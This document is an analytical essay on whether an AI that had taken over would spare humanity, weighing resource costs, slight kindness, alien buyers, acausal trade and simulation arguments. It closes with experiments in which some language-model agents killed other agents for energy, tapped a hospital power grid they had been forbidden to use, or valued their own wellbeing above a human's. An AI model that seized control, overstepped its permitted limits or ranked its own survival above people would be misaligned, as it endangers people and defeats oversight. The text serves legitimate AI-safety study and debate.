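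The pension is the better analogy, since humanity isn't a stranger picked at random. But it is persuasive because most people would feel sorry for the founder or think that Arnault owed him something, and an AI with feelings like these would not be indifferent to humans. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", but he thinks that whether Arnault would depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on his having $170 billion.

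An AI that owned only the Earth could still keep humanity alive if it cared to, because feeding everyone would take 800 gigawatts, about four millionths of the sunlight that falls on the planet. Owning a galaxy wouldn't give an AI a reason to keep people alive if it didn't care about them.

### Taking the Sun and the biosphere

In the regional model, an AI with solar panels in the asteroid belt still has reason to strip the Earth. Soares makes the same point about the Sun and the biosphere in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he argues that an AI can harvest both as long as each yields more energy than it takes to collect. Harvesting the Sun alone would kill people, because the Earth would freeze without sunlight.

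He adds that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on a square metre, though he is recalling a calculation he says he hasn't done for years. As a rough check, living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which corresponds to about 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter. At 18 million joules per kilogram, roughly what dry wood gives, burning it all would release 2 × 10²² joules, compared with about 1.5 × 10²² joules in the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a day.

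Averaged over the planet, the biosphere stores a little more than one day's worth of sunlight. But plants hold about four-fifths of that energy, and nearly all of them are on land, which covers only about three-tenths of the surface, so a square metre of land stores nearly four days' worth. Only about half of the sunlight gets through the atmosphere, so a collector on the ground would take between seven and eight days to receive the same energy. Soares's figure of ten days is therefore roughly right for a typical square metre of land, too low for a forest and much too high for the open sea.

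How much this energy is worth to an AI depends on how large its industry has grown:

| Power the AI already has | How long the biosphere's energy would last it |
|---|---|
| 12 trillion watts, about what humanity uses now | 53 years |
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | a little over a day |
| All the Sun's output | 50 millionths of a second |

The biosphere would be most useful as fuel at the start, when an AI is short of power and the plants on Earth hold fifty years' supply. Soares thinks the extra energy could speed up the AI's thinking or its space probes, so that it reached more galaxies before they moved too far away. Christiano calls this gain a rounding error beside the delay from keeping the Earth livable. He is probably right about an AI that grows quickly. If it doubles its power every month, it goes from the top row of the table to the middle one in fourteen months, and after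 that burning all the plants on Earth would save it about a day. With a day's delay, it would lose roughly half a trillionth of the reachable universe. Even that loss is enough for Soares's argument if the AI is completely indifferent to humans.

Christiano also thinks that a ruined climate is much more likely to kill people than a Dyson shell blocking their sunlight. An AI that had surrounded the Sun would have plenty of time to light the Earth with mirrors or lamps, but it would have to decide whether to protect the climate while it was still building its first factories.

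### What raises the price

These fractions come from adding up resources over billions of years, so they apply only to an AI willing to wait that long. Greenblatt names impatience as one of the main reasons a slight wish to keep humans alive might not be enough to save them. An AI with the discount factor of 0.9 a year from the earlier tax example would lose almost 0.9 per cent of everything it valued by delaying its plans a month, about 500 million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose. To lose less than a billionth from the same delay, an AI would have to discount the future by less than about 12 parts in a billion each year.

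Impatience also makes most of the abundant resources in space nearly worthless to the AI. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the galaxies within range would take 30 billion years. An AI that discounted the future by only a billionth a year would give the last of those galaxies almost no weight, and one with a discount factor of 0.9 would care about little outside the solar system. Delay therefore makes an impatient AI more dangerous to humans, whereas a patient one could be more dangerous when machines take time to recoup the resources spent building them.

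Greenblatt says, somewhat reassuringly, that an impatient AI is less likely to take over in the first place. Much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time a takeover succeeded, so it might prefer to make a deal with people early.

A race between AIs can just as sharply increase what one of them loses by sparing humans. Suppose two AIs are the same size and both double every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up half as large as its rival, with a third of their combined resources instead of half. It has lost a third of the share it would have had, whereas a singleton would lose one part in 60 billion from the same pause. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. One competitor can gain a great deal at another's expense by going a few days faster, even though society as a whole gains almost nothing. The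 rivals could in principle agree to spare the Earth, and Greenblatt expects trouble only if they fail to coordinate.

A singleton would face a rival superintelligence only if people built one. Soares argues that killing people would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to catch every attempt, particularly when they would be trying hard to hide it. If he is right, even an AI with no use for the Earth's resources would have a reason to kill them.

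The researcher Carl Shulman replied that guards would also take few resources. The AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to each person, and he didn't think they would use much energy compared with people's own bodies. Ten guards per person at 100 watts each would need 8 trillion watts, or about one 50-trillionth of the Sun's output. The AI wouldn't have to invent anything new, because it would already be using the same machines to protect everything else it owned. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise argues that with a large enough advantage over humanity, an AI could ensure its survival using few resources, whatever dangers people might pose later.

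Shulman seems right about the guards' energy, but the guards could also fail. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad for the AI as five years of delay. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could get the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion while spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. If serious trouble means losing a tenth of what the AI owns, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is as bad as six months of delay, which is more than Christiano's guess for keeping the Earth livable. So the remaining risk could easily be the largest part of what the AI loses by sparing people. The expected loss from that risk would still be only a tenth of a billionth of what the AI owns, and the AI could reduce it further by keeping people away from chip factories.

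Leaving humans alive may also require some of the AI's attention. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never look after tiny priorities well when these are unrelated to their other work, even if they need few resources. Most firms could afford to water one particular tree on the other side of the world, but nobody would remember to do it. He thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers it possible but unlikely that an AI would have a slight wish to save humans and never get round to it.

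### A billionth of the universe

Suppose leaving humans alive takes less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Whether that loss matters to the AI depends on what it uses the resources for. A one-month delay would lose it a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars. A person wouldn't notice losing a billionth of their savings, because the last penny does nothing for them, but an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would care about the loss, since it can make as many paperclips from the last galaxy as from the first.

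To make this precise, let $R$ be the AI's resources, $\epsilon$ the fraction it gives up to spare people, and $h$ whatever value it places on their survival. If the AI has linear returns, each extra unit of resources is worth as much to it as the one before. It then spares people only if

$$h > \epsilon R$$

If it has diminishing returns, each extra unit is worth less. A common way to model this is to make the value of resources equal to their logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same amount. The AI then spares people if

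$$h > -\ln(1-\epsilon) \approx \epsilon$$

If the AI's utility is linear in resources, it must value humanity more than the 25 billion stars to leave humans alive, and this threshold rises with its resources. If its utility is logarithmic, the threshold doesn't depend on $R$, and the AI needs to value humanity only about one forty-billionth as much as doubling its resources.

The same bargain looks very different to an AI with linear returns. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay takes 10³⁵ operations a second as a low estimate of the computing an AI could eventually get from a kilogram of matter. If a person weighs 80 kilograms and needs a hundred times that weight in surroundings, keeping them alive for one second means forgoing about 10³⁹ operations. He calculates that all of today's computers would need 3 billion years to do that many, and concludes that an AI won't keep anyone in a biological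 body. But the matter set aside for all eight billion people would be only about one part in 10¹¹ of the Earth's mass.

Yudkowsky doubts that diminishing returns would save anyone, because an AI trained by trial and error might end up with a hundred different goals. Probably at least one of them could always be served a little better with more energy, which would be enough to make the AI want all of the Sun's output. Suppose we add a small linear goal to the logarithmic model, so that each galaxy is worth an extra billionth of a unit on the scale where doubling the AI's resources is worth 0.69. The AI then loses about fifteen times as much from a month's delay through the linear goal as through the logarithmic one. A small goal without diminishing returns can therefore outweigh the others once the AI has enough resources. Yudkowsky compares the AI to the chess program Stockfish, which defends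 every pawn even when it would win without them, because making it let one go would take extra design.

Another commenter accused Greenblatt of assuming diminishing returns without saying so. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, he wrote, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. Even somebody who likes some variety might buy only their five favourite fruits, which would leave out apples if they ranked tenth. In the same way, an AI that values the Earth slightly would still choose a galaxy over it every time.

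The commenter also thought that an AI with only a slight preference for sparing the Earth might not complete a long plan to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sparing the Earth takes ten steps, and that the AI decides afresh at each step, with a one in ten chance of choosing to spare it. The chance that it completes all ten steps is one in ten billion.

Greenblatt denied that he was assuming diminishing returns. By slight caring he means a willingness to devote about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources to something, however large those resources are. The fruit buyer instead has a slight preference, which disappears as soon as something better is on offer. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep humans alive, since it would have no reason to treat the matter people were using differently from any other. But he doesn't think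 all minds are like this. He suggested that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

This answers the charge of a hidden assumption, but only by defining caring to include a willingness to give up resources. The commenter replied that setting aside a fixed share is a good description of some human behaviour, and of minds pictured as a parliament of competing parts, but a bad one of AI systems trained by reward. Somebody else went further and argued that a superintelligence which ignored the difference between one galaxy and twenty would be bad at many other things. That doesn't follow, because a person can understand the difference and still refuse to murder for the extra galaxies. Greenblatt's example shows that such minds are possible, since people have them, but not that training would produce one.

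They were arguing about an AI with at least a faint wish for people to live, and whether an AI is likely to have one is a separate question. For an indifferent AI, $h$ is zero. Greater wealth can make $\epsilon$ smaller, and diminishing returns can make a given loss matter less, but neither gives the AI a motive to spare people. As long as it gains more from taking the Earth than it uses up in doing so, both conditions for sparing them fail.

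## Whether slight concern or outside parties would save humans

A singleton would give up so little by sparing humans that even a weak motive to do so might save them. The AI might care about people slightly as a by-product of its training, or somebody else might care about them and make sparing them worthwhile for the AI.

### Caring a trillionth

Paul Christiano defended the possibility that slight concern would save humans in a 2023 online exchange with Nate Soares about whether AIs would share humanity's broader values. He used "kindness" to mean respect for the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on them. He was describing an AI that cared slightly about humans and would make a trivial effort for them but no real sacrifice.

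His evidence is how people treat weaker creatures. People kill cows for some benefit, but he doesn't think they would for an arbitrarily small one. He is confident that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weak agents. Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent mind, so he found it strange that Soares and Yudkowsky seemed about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

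Christiano also argued that a mind with many messy preferences has many chances to end up with a kind one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a thousand minor preferences, each with a one in a thousand chance of including some regard for existing people. If the preferences form independently, the chance that at least one includes it is 63 per cent. If they share a source, so that either all of them include it or none do, the chance is still one in a thousand. He added that training would do little to remove such a small preference, because an AI loses almost nothing by having it.

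Christiano thinks human kindness gives some reason to expect kindness in AIs. One objection is that humans also like art, which is no reason to expect that AIs will. Christiano answered that people ask whether AIs will like art because they like it themselves, whereas any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it. He therefore considers humanity a fair sample of one. But the sample comes from evolved social animals, and AIs come about in a very different way.

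That difference is central for Yudkowsky, who attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents. For instance, humans needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track exactly who was related to whom, and understood each other through empathy. Christiano thought the list supported his own side, because if ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, other minds would probably have a few of them or different ones of their own. AI developers also train their systems to imitate human writing and reward them for behaving kindly.

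In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares rejects a similar hope, that developers could easily make an AI care about humans as people care about each other. Such an AI might cooperate with humans even if it didn't share their taste in art or humour, but Soares thinks making an AI compassionate is about as hard as the whole problem of giving it the values its developers intend. People can often tell who only pretends to care about them, and they avoid making deals with such people, so humans benefit from caring in a way that others can verify. But a singleton doesn't need anybody's trust, so it would have to go on caring about people after this had stopped being useful, as many humans do with animals.

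Christiano found one objection compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were still fairly dumb, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, so it could learn to be kind only when kindness is useful to it. He thinks this would happen only if kindness were a real disadvantage in the training tasks. Competition could have a similar effect before any AI became a singleton. If AIs build other AIs over many generations, the ones that devote everything to gaining power may crowd out the rest. Ryan Greenblatt replied that an AI with a slight regard for humans could still put power first and act on that regard later. A singleton that took power early would also have had less time to lose its regard for humans.

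### What kindness would mean

Soares granted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on them in precisely the right way. But he thought Christiano's idea of kindness was too vague. An AI might satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes, and only the most careful people might survive. It would also have to decide what a baby wants, and whether satisfying the baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

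He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping fish become creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, he guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it about friendship instead of giving it what it already wanted.

Christiano replied that normal people try something else when they learn that a creature hates their help. An AI doesn't need a theory of human values to find out that humans don't want it to murder them, because it can ask. Soares was more worried about help that people would accept. They might agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, like a teenager with the power to make a foolish philosophy permanent. Another participant suggested that an AI worried about this could leave people alone. That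 seems right for advice and wishes, but the AI would still have to keep its factories from ruining the climate.

By the end of the exchange, Soares had changed his view slightly. He thought there was plausibly at least a one in a thousand chance that an unaligned AI would keep the people who already exist and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

This possibility is a problem for Greenblatt's idea that an AI might set aside a fixed share of its resources for humans. Although people would not have to compete with the AI's other uses for that share, they would still have to compete with other versions of humanity. If redesigned people who used less energy and never complained gave the AI 1 per cent more of whatever it values about humans, it would spend the whole share on them and nothing on anyone alive today.

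The replacements might not be recognisably human. Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the exchange, speculated that the ideal human for an AI trained on text might be a process that was much better at producing internet text than any person. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight suggested that an AI might value one particular computation in the human brain and cover the world with chips that perform it. To save anyone alive today, the AI would have to value particular people, as most of us value our friends and would not let someone take them apart to build better ones.

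Habryka doubted that regard for existing creatures would survive a superintelligence's reflection on its own values. He compared this regard to earlier people's concern for the gods in the sky and the spirits that made their plants grow. Most people who stopped caring about these beings did so because they stopped believing in them, not because they became crueller, and an AI might similarly decide that "existing weak agents" was a confused idea. Greenblatt thought this was implausible, because most humans, however long they reflected, would still want to preserve people who wanted to go on living. He may well be right about humans, but an AI would be reflecting on values that came from a different process.

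### Small unkind preferences

Wei Dai, another participant, asked why an AI that had picked up a trillionth of human kindness would not have picked up other human tastes to the same degree. It might enjoy watching its enemies suffer, or having arbitrary power over others. He said that, from a purely selfish perspective, he might prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on all its small desires about humans.

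Christiano claimed only that an AI wouldn't be so indifferent to people that it used them for their atoms. He agreed that its preferences about people could still conflict with their own. He expected spite to be much rarer in AIs than in humans because he couldn't see what an AI would gain from it in training. Wei Dai suggested that AIs could become spiteful if developers trained them to compete with each other or tried to give them a sense of justice.

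The way people treat animals is evidence both for and against the idea that slight concern would save humans. Humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but they spend far more on raising and killing them for food. The animal-welfare budget alone therefore doesn't show how well chickens are treated. Likewise, even if kindness made up a trillionth of an AI's motivation, we would need to know what else it wanted from people. If sparing people takes almost no resources, a very weak dislike of them could cancel out an equally weak concern.

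Christiano's argument is a good reason to think there is more than a tiny chance that an AI would have some regard for humans, but a much weaker reason to expect the kind of regard that would let them live as they wished.

### Aliens as buyers and witnesses

Even an AI with no regard for humans might keep them to sell. Soares and Yudkowsky both take seriously a possibility that would work roughly as follows:

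1. Before it clears the Earth, the AI scans people's brains, or sets some people aside alive.
2. It stores the scans while it spreads through space.
3. Perhaps a billion years later, it meets an alien civilisation.
4. If the aliens care about minds like ours, they pay for the scans with something the AI wants.
5. The aliens revive the people and give them somewhere to live.

Humans take no part in this deal. Soares stresses that they would be dead in the meantime and relying on the compassion of strangers.

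Whether the AI would preserve humans to sell to aliens depends on the chance of a sale and the likely price. Greenblatt's rough estimate was that preserving everyone as uploads would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. With a 1 per cent chance of finding willing buyers, the price would have to exceed a hundred trillionths of those resources, or about two of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. That is a lot to pay, though perhaps not for aliens with more galaxies than they can use. The AI could also scan far fewer people. If the aliens mainly wanted to preserve the species, a thousand scans might satisfy them nearly as well as eight billion.

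Aliens might also learn how the AI had treated its makers and use that to decide whether to trust it. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addresses a future unfriendly AI directly and gives it several instrumental reasons not to exterminate humanity. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI could spare humans to show other superintelligences that it was a reliable partner, and that this would take relatively few resources. The AI might need millions of years to be sure that no other superintelligences existed, and by then it would control so much else that the atoms in human bodies would hardly matter.

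The objection is that killing humans would reveal little to aliens about how the AI treats equals, since humans could do nothing to it either way. People can similarly eat meat and still keep their promises to each other. Aliens would also have to find out what the AI had done to humans. They would hardly need that history if they could read the AI's mind well enough to see whether it would cheat them, and if they couldn't, the AI might be able to fake it. Reputation is therefore most useful when aliens can check the AI's past more easily than its intentions. It would also have to affect their decision enough to make up for what the AI gave up by sparing humans.

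### Deals with parties the AI will never meet

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can each predict how the other decides. To see how that could work, consider Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers you two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already inside. Under logical decision theory, you treat your choice as settling what an accurate predictor would have predicted, so you take only the second. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, this is better whenever

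$$1{,}000{,}000\,p > 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p) + 1{,}000$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 50.05 per cent.

Some people hoped that an AI with such a decision theory would also cooperate with humanity by leaving it a few stars. In 2022, Soares answered that these agents cooperate only when they expect to get more of what they want by doing so, not because they like cooperating. This usually means that the other party's action must depend on theirs. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the second box whatever you do, logical decision theory tells you to take both boxes. In a prisoner's dilemma, it normally tells you to betray a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's action is fixed.

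He imagined a human who could keep a paperclip-making AI locked in a box and offered to release it in return for half the universe. He expected the AI to hack or manipulate the human, but assumed for the sake of argument that it couldn't. The human studies the AI, guesses that there is a 50 per cent chance it will keep the deal, and releases it, because an expected quarter of the universe sounds better than whatever the next AI would leave. But the human would release a treacherous AI on the same guess, and that AI would keep the whole universe.

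So the AI has a reason to keep its promise only if the human can tell whether this particular AI would, even after it has become far more intelligent. Soares thought the AI might hide parts of its mind that humans would overlook but an alien superintelligence would notice. It could then keep its promises to the alien and break those it made to humans. The human would also have to say what to do with the other half of the universe, in terms precise enough for a mind that doesn't think in English. Soares guessed that anyone who could do all this could probably build an AI that wanted to help people in the first place.

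Asking the AI for less makes its choice closer, but Soares didn't think this would be enough to save humans. He estimated that a single star system is about one part in 10²⁴ of what the AI could reach. To justify keeping that system, the AI would have to be very sure that its makers had no idea whether it would give it up. Ruling out a chance as small as one in 10²⁴ takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide. Soares thought a superintelligence could get that much, for example by scanning its makers' brains.

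An AI might also make a deal with a distant civilisation, without either side ever hearing from the other. This civilisation might be much better at predicting the AI than the people who release it, and might even be in another universe, if there are others. Suppose the AI wants paperclips, and the civilisation wants humans to survive and can work out what AIs elsewhere are likely to do. The civilisation makes paperclips if it predicts that the AI would spare its makers. The AI works out that such civilisations probably exist, and spares people because it values the distant paperclips more than the Earth.

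Soares gave several reasons to doubt that anyone would offer an AI enough to spare humans. Even friendly civilisations care about many other things, which would compete with saving us for resources. If they want flourishing societies, they can create them with fewer resources in places that they or a friendly AI already control. This second objection works against a civilisation that wants as many happy people as possible, but not against one that cares about the eight billion people already here, because it can't get them anywhere else. Soares conceded that aliens somewhere might have so much matter that they would trade some of it to have a few species spared, but he didn't think we should count on this.

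The AI might not reason this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents with acausal decision theories don't necessarily acquire more material resources than others, so we can't assume that competition will select for them. An AI that considered only what its actions cause would ignore distant paperclips it couldn't affect. Christiano still thought acausal considerations mattered more than the AI's own kindness, as far as the two can be told apart. People often spare the weak because they would want the same if their positions were reversed, which is partly kindness and partly something like a bargain.

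### An AI that might be in a test

The AI might also spare people because it suspected it was in a simulation. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) defends this idea against Soares. He traces it to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson and notes that it appears briefly in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

Suppose there are many worlds like ours, and in some of them humans keep control of AI and come to own much of the universe. Those humans could use part of this wealth to simulate AIs that seem to have taken over. If a simulated AI spares its humans, the real humans outside make paperclips for it. An AI that had actually taken over would have to consider whether it was simulated.

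To see how much the humans would have to pay, let $p$ be the proportion of worlds in which they keep control and $\epsilon$ the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up to spare people. In the worlds where humans win, they spend a fraction $r$ of their resources on paperclips for AIs that would show mercy. If the AI cares equally about paperclips in every world, and humans predict it correctly, it does better by sparing people whenever

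$$p\,r > (1-p)\,\epsilon$$

If humans keep control in one world in a thousand and $\epsilon$ is a billionth, $r$ has to be about a millionth. Humans would then give up 20,000 galaxies in the world they control to save humanity in the other 999, or about 20 galaxies for each world saved. If $p$ is below about one in a billion, even giving up everything they owned would not be enough.

So the argument depends on how often humans really keep control. Habryka, who found it stronger than the argument from kindness, pointed out that it requires some chance of solving the alignment problem. The argument also can't rely on people's present uncertainty alone, because a singleton will know that humans lost control in its own world and will need a reason to think that they kept it in others.

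In his 2022 essay, Soares considered a promise that was much less attractive to the AI. Humans would ask for half the universe and later use some of their half to run copies of the AI, giving it about 1 per cent of the universe as a reward. The AI would end up with 51 per cent by cooperating and 100 per cent by refusing. The deal is much better for the AI when humans ask only for a planet and the reward comes from worlds where they won.

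Soares also thought an AI could tell when it was in the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation its developers could run. It could check by solving problems that need a huge amount of computing, or by seeing whether the stock market reacted realistically to its trades. This seems right for developers trying to fool a young AI with today's computers, but a civilisation that owned whole galaxies could make a much more convincing simulation.

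How sure the AI must be that it is in a simulation before it spares people depends on its decision theory. If it follows causal decision theory and expects a simulator to give it a thousandth of a universe for sparing people, it will do so only if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is more than about one in a million. An AI that follows logical decision theory could spare people even if it were certain it was in the real world, because humans elsewhere would base their rewards on how AIs like it behave.

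Soares also objected that simulators might reward almost anything, such as an AI pursuing its own goals well or filling the universe with corkscrews. If the AI has no idea what the simulators want, these possibilities roughly cancel out. But while it is hard to think of anyone who would reward corkscrews, humans who had narrowly avoided losing their world would have an obvious reason to reward mercy.

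Some people have suggested punishing simulated AIs that kill their humans. Soares expected an AI that follows logical decision theory to ignore such threats, since giving in would encourage others to make them. This objection doesn't apply to offering the AI something in exchange for sparing humans. But such an offer works only if the AI wants what people elsewhere can give it, and an AI that cares only about its own universe would not value paperclips made in another.

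### If the universe is a Dark Forest

Other civilisations might make the AI less merciful. According to the Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, nobody has heard from aliens because any civilisation that reveals itself risks destruction. Every civilisation wants to survive and needs matter, which is limited. None can be sure what a distant civilisation intends, or how powerful it will be by the time a message arrives, so the safest policy may be to hide and to destroy anyone you find.

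Naudé considers the Dark Forest hypothesis as an answer to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no aliens. He expects any extraterrestrial intelligence would most probably be an AI. He concludes that if the universe is a Dark Forest, humanity may be in danger from alien AIs as well as its own. He suggests that economists could study whether to attempt contact and how to deter an attack, but warns that such speculation may be a distraction.

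Suppose the AI finds another civilisation that has a one in a million chance of destroying it. If the AI could otherwise use the whole reachable universe, this risk is as bad as losing 20,000 galaxies, so it might strike first even if the attack used up the resources of a thousand galaxies. Great intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent such an attack. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* explains that two sides can each choose their best strategy given what they know and still end up in a conflict that leaves both worse off than a settlement they could have reached.

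None of this gives a singleton much reason to attack humans, whom it can already watch and control, but it does make them harder for outsiders to save. Aliens who stay hidden won't offer to buy brain scans, and a reputation for mercy is of little use among aliens who attack anyone they detect. Human radio signals might also reveal the AI's position, although an AI that surrounded the Sun with warm machinery would be far more conspicuous.

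If the AI decided to hide, it might have to do without a Dyson shell and most of the resources in space. Sparing people would then take a much larger share of its resources. Feeding eight billion people would take a negligible part of the Sun's output, but nearly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. An AI that lived on this sunlight alone and was willing to give people a billionth of it could feed only about one person in 5,000.

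The same fear could also make an AI more merciful. If it expects to meet something stronger one day, it might want powerful minds in general to spare weak ones. But sparing humans would help it only if the stronger mind could learn of or predict that choice, and cared about it.

### What survival would look like

Each of these possibilities depends on something different, and would save people in a different form.

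| Why the AI might spare people | What this mainly depends on | What people might get |
|---|---|---|
| It cares about them slightly | Training | Anything from ordinary life to a reserve for altered humans |
| Aliens would buy them | Facts about the universe: whether such aliens exist and what they would pay | Storage as scans, and perhaps revival much later |
| It wants a good reputation | Facts about the universe: whether strangers exist and can check its past | Enough of a life to impress the strangers |
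| Distant civilisations would reward it | The AI's decision theory, and whether those civilisations exist and care | Whatever the distant civilisations will pay for |
| It may be in a simulation | How often humans keep control and what they reward, as well as the AI's decision theory | Probably ordinary life on Earth, if humans set the terms |

Training matters to some extent in every row, because developers can use it to shape the AI's goals and probably its decision theory. They have no influence over whether there are kind aliens nearby.

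What happens to people also depends on how much the AI is willing to give up for them. A trillionth of the starlight within reach is as much as a hundred million Suns give off, which would be plenty for eight billion people. But delaying its expansion by less than two days would lose the AI that same trillionth. If protecting the Earth's climate required a longer delay, the AI might scan or freeze people instead, and give them a comfortable life later. If the AI were willing to give up a billionth, Christiano didn't think anyone would have to die.

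People disagree about whether uploads would count as survival. Most people Soares met doubted that an upload would really be them, and he thought most would regard it as death if the AI destroyed their bodies and later ran copies of their brains. On a reserve, people would keep their bodies, but the AI would decide where they lived and perhaps whom they could have children with. Even if people lived ordinary lives on Earth, they couldn't remove the AI or build a rival to it. Wei Dai worried that talk of kindness would lead readers to imagine a small utopia of long, happy lives.

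People might also have to accept a limit on how many children they had. If the population doubled every 25 years, as the settler population of the United States once did, then within about 440 years growing its food would take all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, even if crops wasted none of it. A trillionth of the reachable starlight would support this growth for less than 1,900 years, even if people could use it all at once. Soares described the hopeful outcome as a good future that was small, limited and "ultimately-childless".

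## What current AI systems do when they can share or take

Nobody can test a singleton, but researchers can give today's AI systems a limited resource and see whether they share, trade or take it. These tests use large language models, which learn from a huge amount of human writing before their developers train them further. Usually a program describes a situation in words, the model picks an action, and the program works out what happens next.

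### Killing another agent for its energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed AI agents on a grid where they used energy every turn and died when it ran out. The agents could collect energy, give some away, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions listed these options but didn't tell the agents to survive.

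In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more to collect. Staying still used one unit a turn, so an agent could gain at most about 20 turns by killing its neighbour. In half of the conditions, the instructions also described the agent as a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with the game sentence | Shared | Shared, with the game sentence |
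|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eight models never attacked, although all eight faced the same shortage. One agent apologised to its neighbour before attacking. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are among the larger models and did not attack.

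They also suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked much less when told it was playing a game. The rates are all multiples of a sixth, so each probably comes from about six trials. If so, a gap as wide as five attacks in six trials versus one in six would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the wording had no effect. Even if being told it was a game did make the difference, GPT-4o may have been playing a role both times, first as a desperate survivor and then as a game player. The victims were AI agents too, so the experiment is more relevant to whether a singleton's workers would get along than to how they would treat people.

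### Taking electricity from hospitals

In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), the possible victims are human. Four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power a turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a grid that yields 10 units at a time. The prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that tapping it is a major ethical violation.

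In two of the three conditions, the agents started with enough power to survive without taking any from the grid. In the most abundant one, agents running on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B still took power from the grid an average of 19.7 times per run. They took 197 units, although the four agents needed only 52 and already had that much. When power was scarce, they took it an average of 31.3 times per run. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never took power from the grid, even when they were about to die.

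About half of the agents that obeyed the rule died. They could all have lived if each had drawn 2.5 units from the battery, but they managed it badly. Few agents of any model gave power to another. Mohammadi and Yavari cite a similar failure in GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which AI agents often used up a shared resource.

This is modest evidence against the abundance objection, since having plenty made the worst models take less but didn't make them stop. The choice of model mattered more than abundance did. Behaviour differed significantly in about 84 per cent of comparisons between two models under the same conditions. That fits Yudkowsky's view that whether an AI spares people depends mainly on its goals.

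The restraint was also easy to change. In the scarce condition, moral instructions in the prompt reduced Qwen's taps of the grid from 31.3 to 20.8. Taps fell to 3.9 when the program instead waited until an agent had tapped the grid, then told it that it felt guilty and recorded this in its memory. But a singleton would control its own instructions, so nobody else could add such messages.

All 11 models were small or old by the standards of 2026. The hospitals also existed only in a prompt, and a model could easily have treated the scenario as fiction. That would make both the theft and the restraint less informative.

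### Asking models what a life is worth

Small regard for humans depends on how an AI weighs people against other things it could have, and researchers have tried asking models about this directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose one, with no option to call it a tie. They swapped the order of the options and asked repeatedly. They then gave each outcome an average value $m$ and a variance $v$, chosen so that the following formula came as close as possible to how often the model picked outcome 1 over outcome 2:

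$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts the difference between the two values into a probability, which is one half when the values are equal. If a model answered at random or kept contradicting itself, no set of values would fit its choices well. The fit was better for larger models.

To compare lives, they varied the number $N$ of people in each group $X$ and fitted the curve

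$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

GPT-4o gave about the same utility $U$ to ten American lives as to one Japanese life, which implies that it would trade the ten for the one. It also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Larger models generally gave lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gained power through physical force, though some capable models were exceptions.

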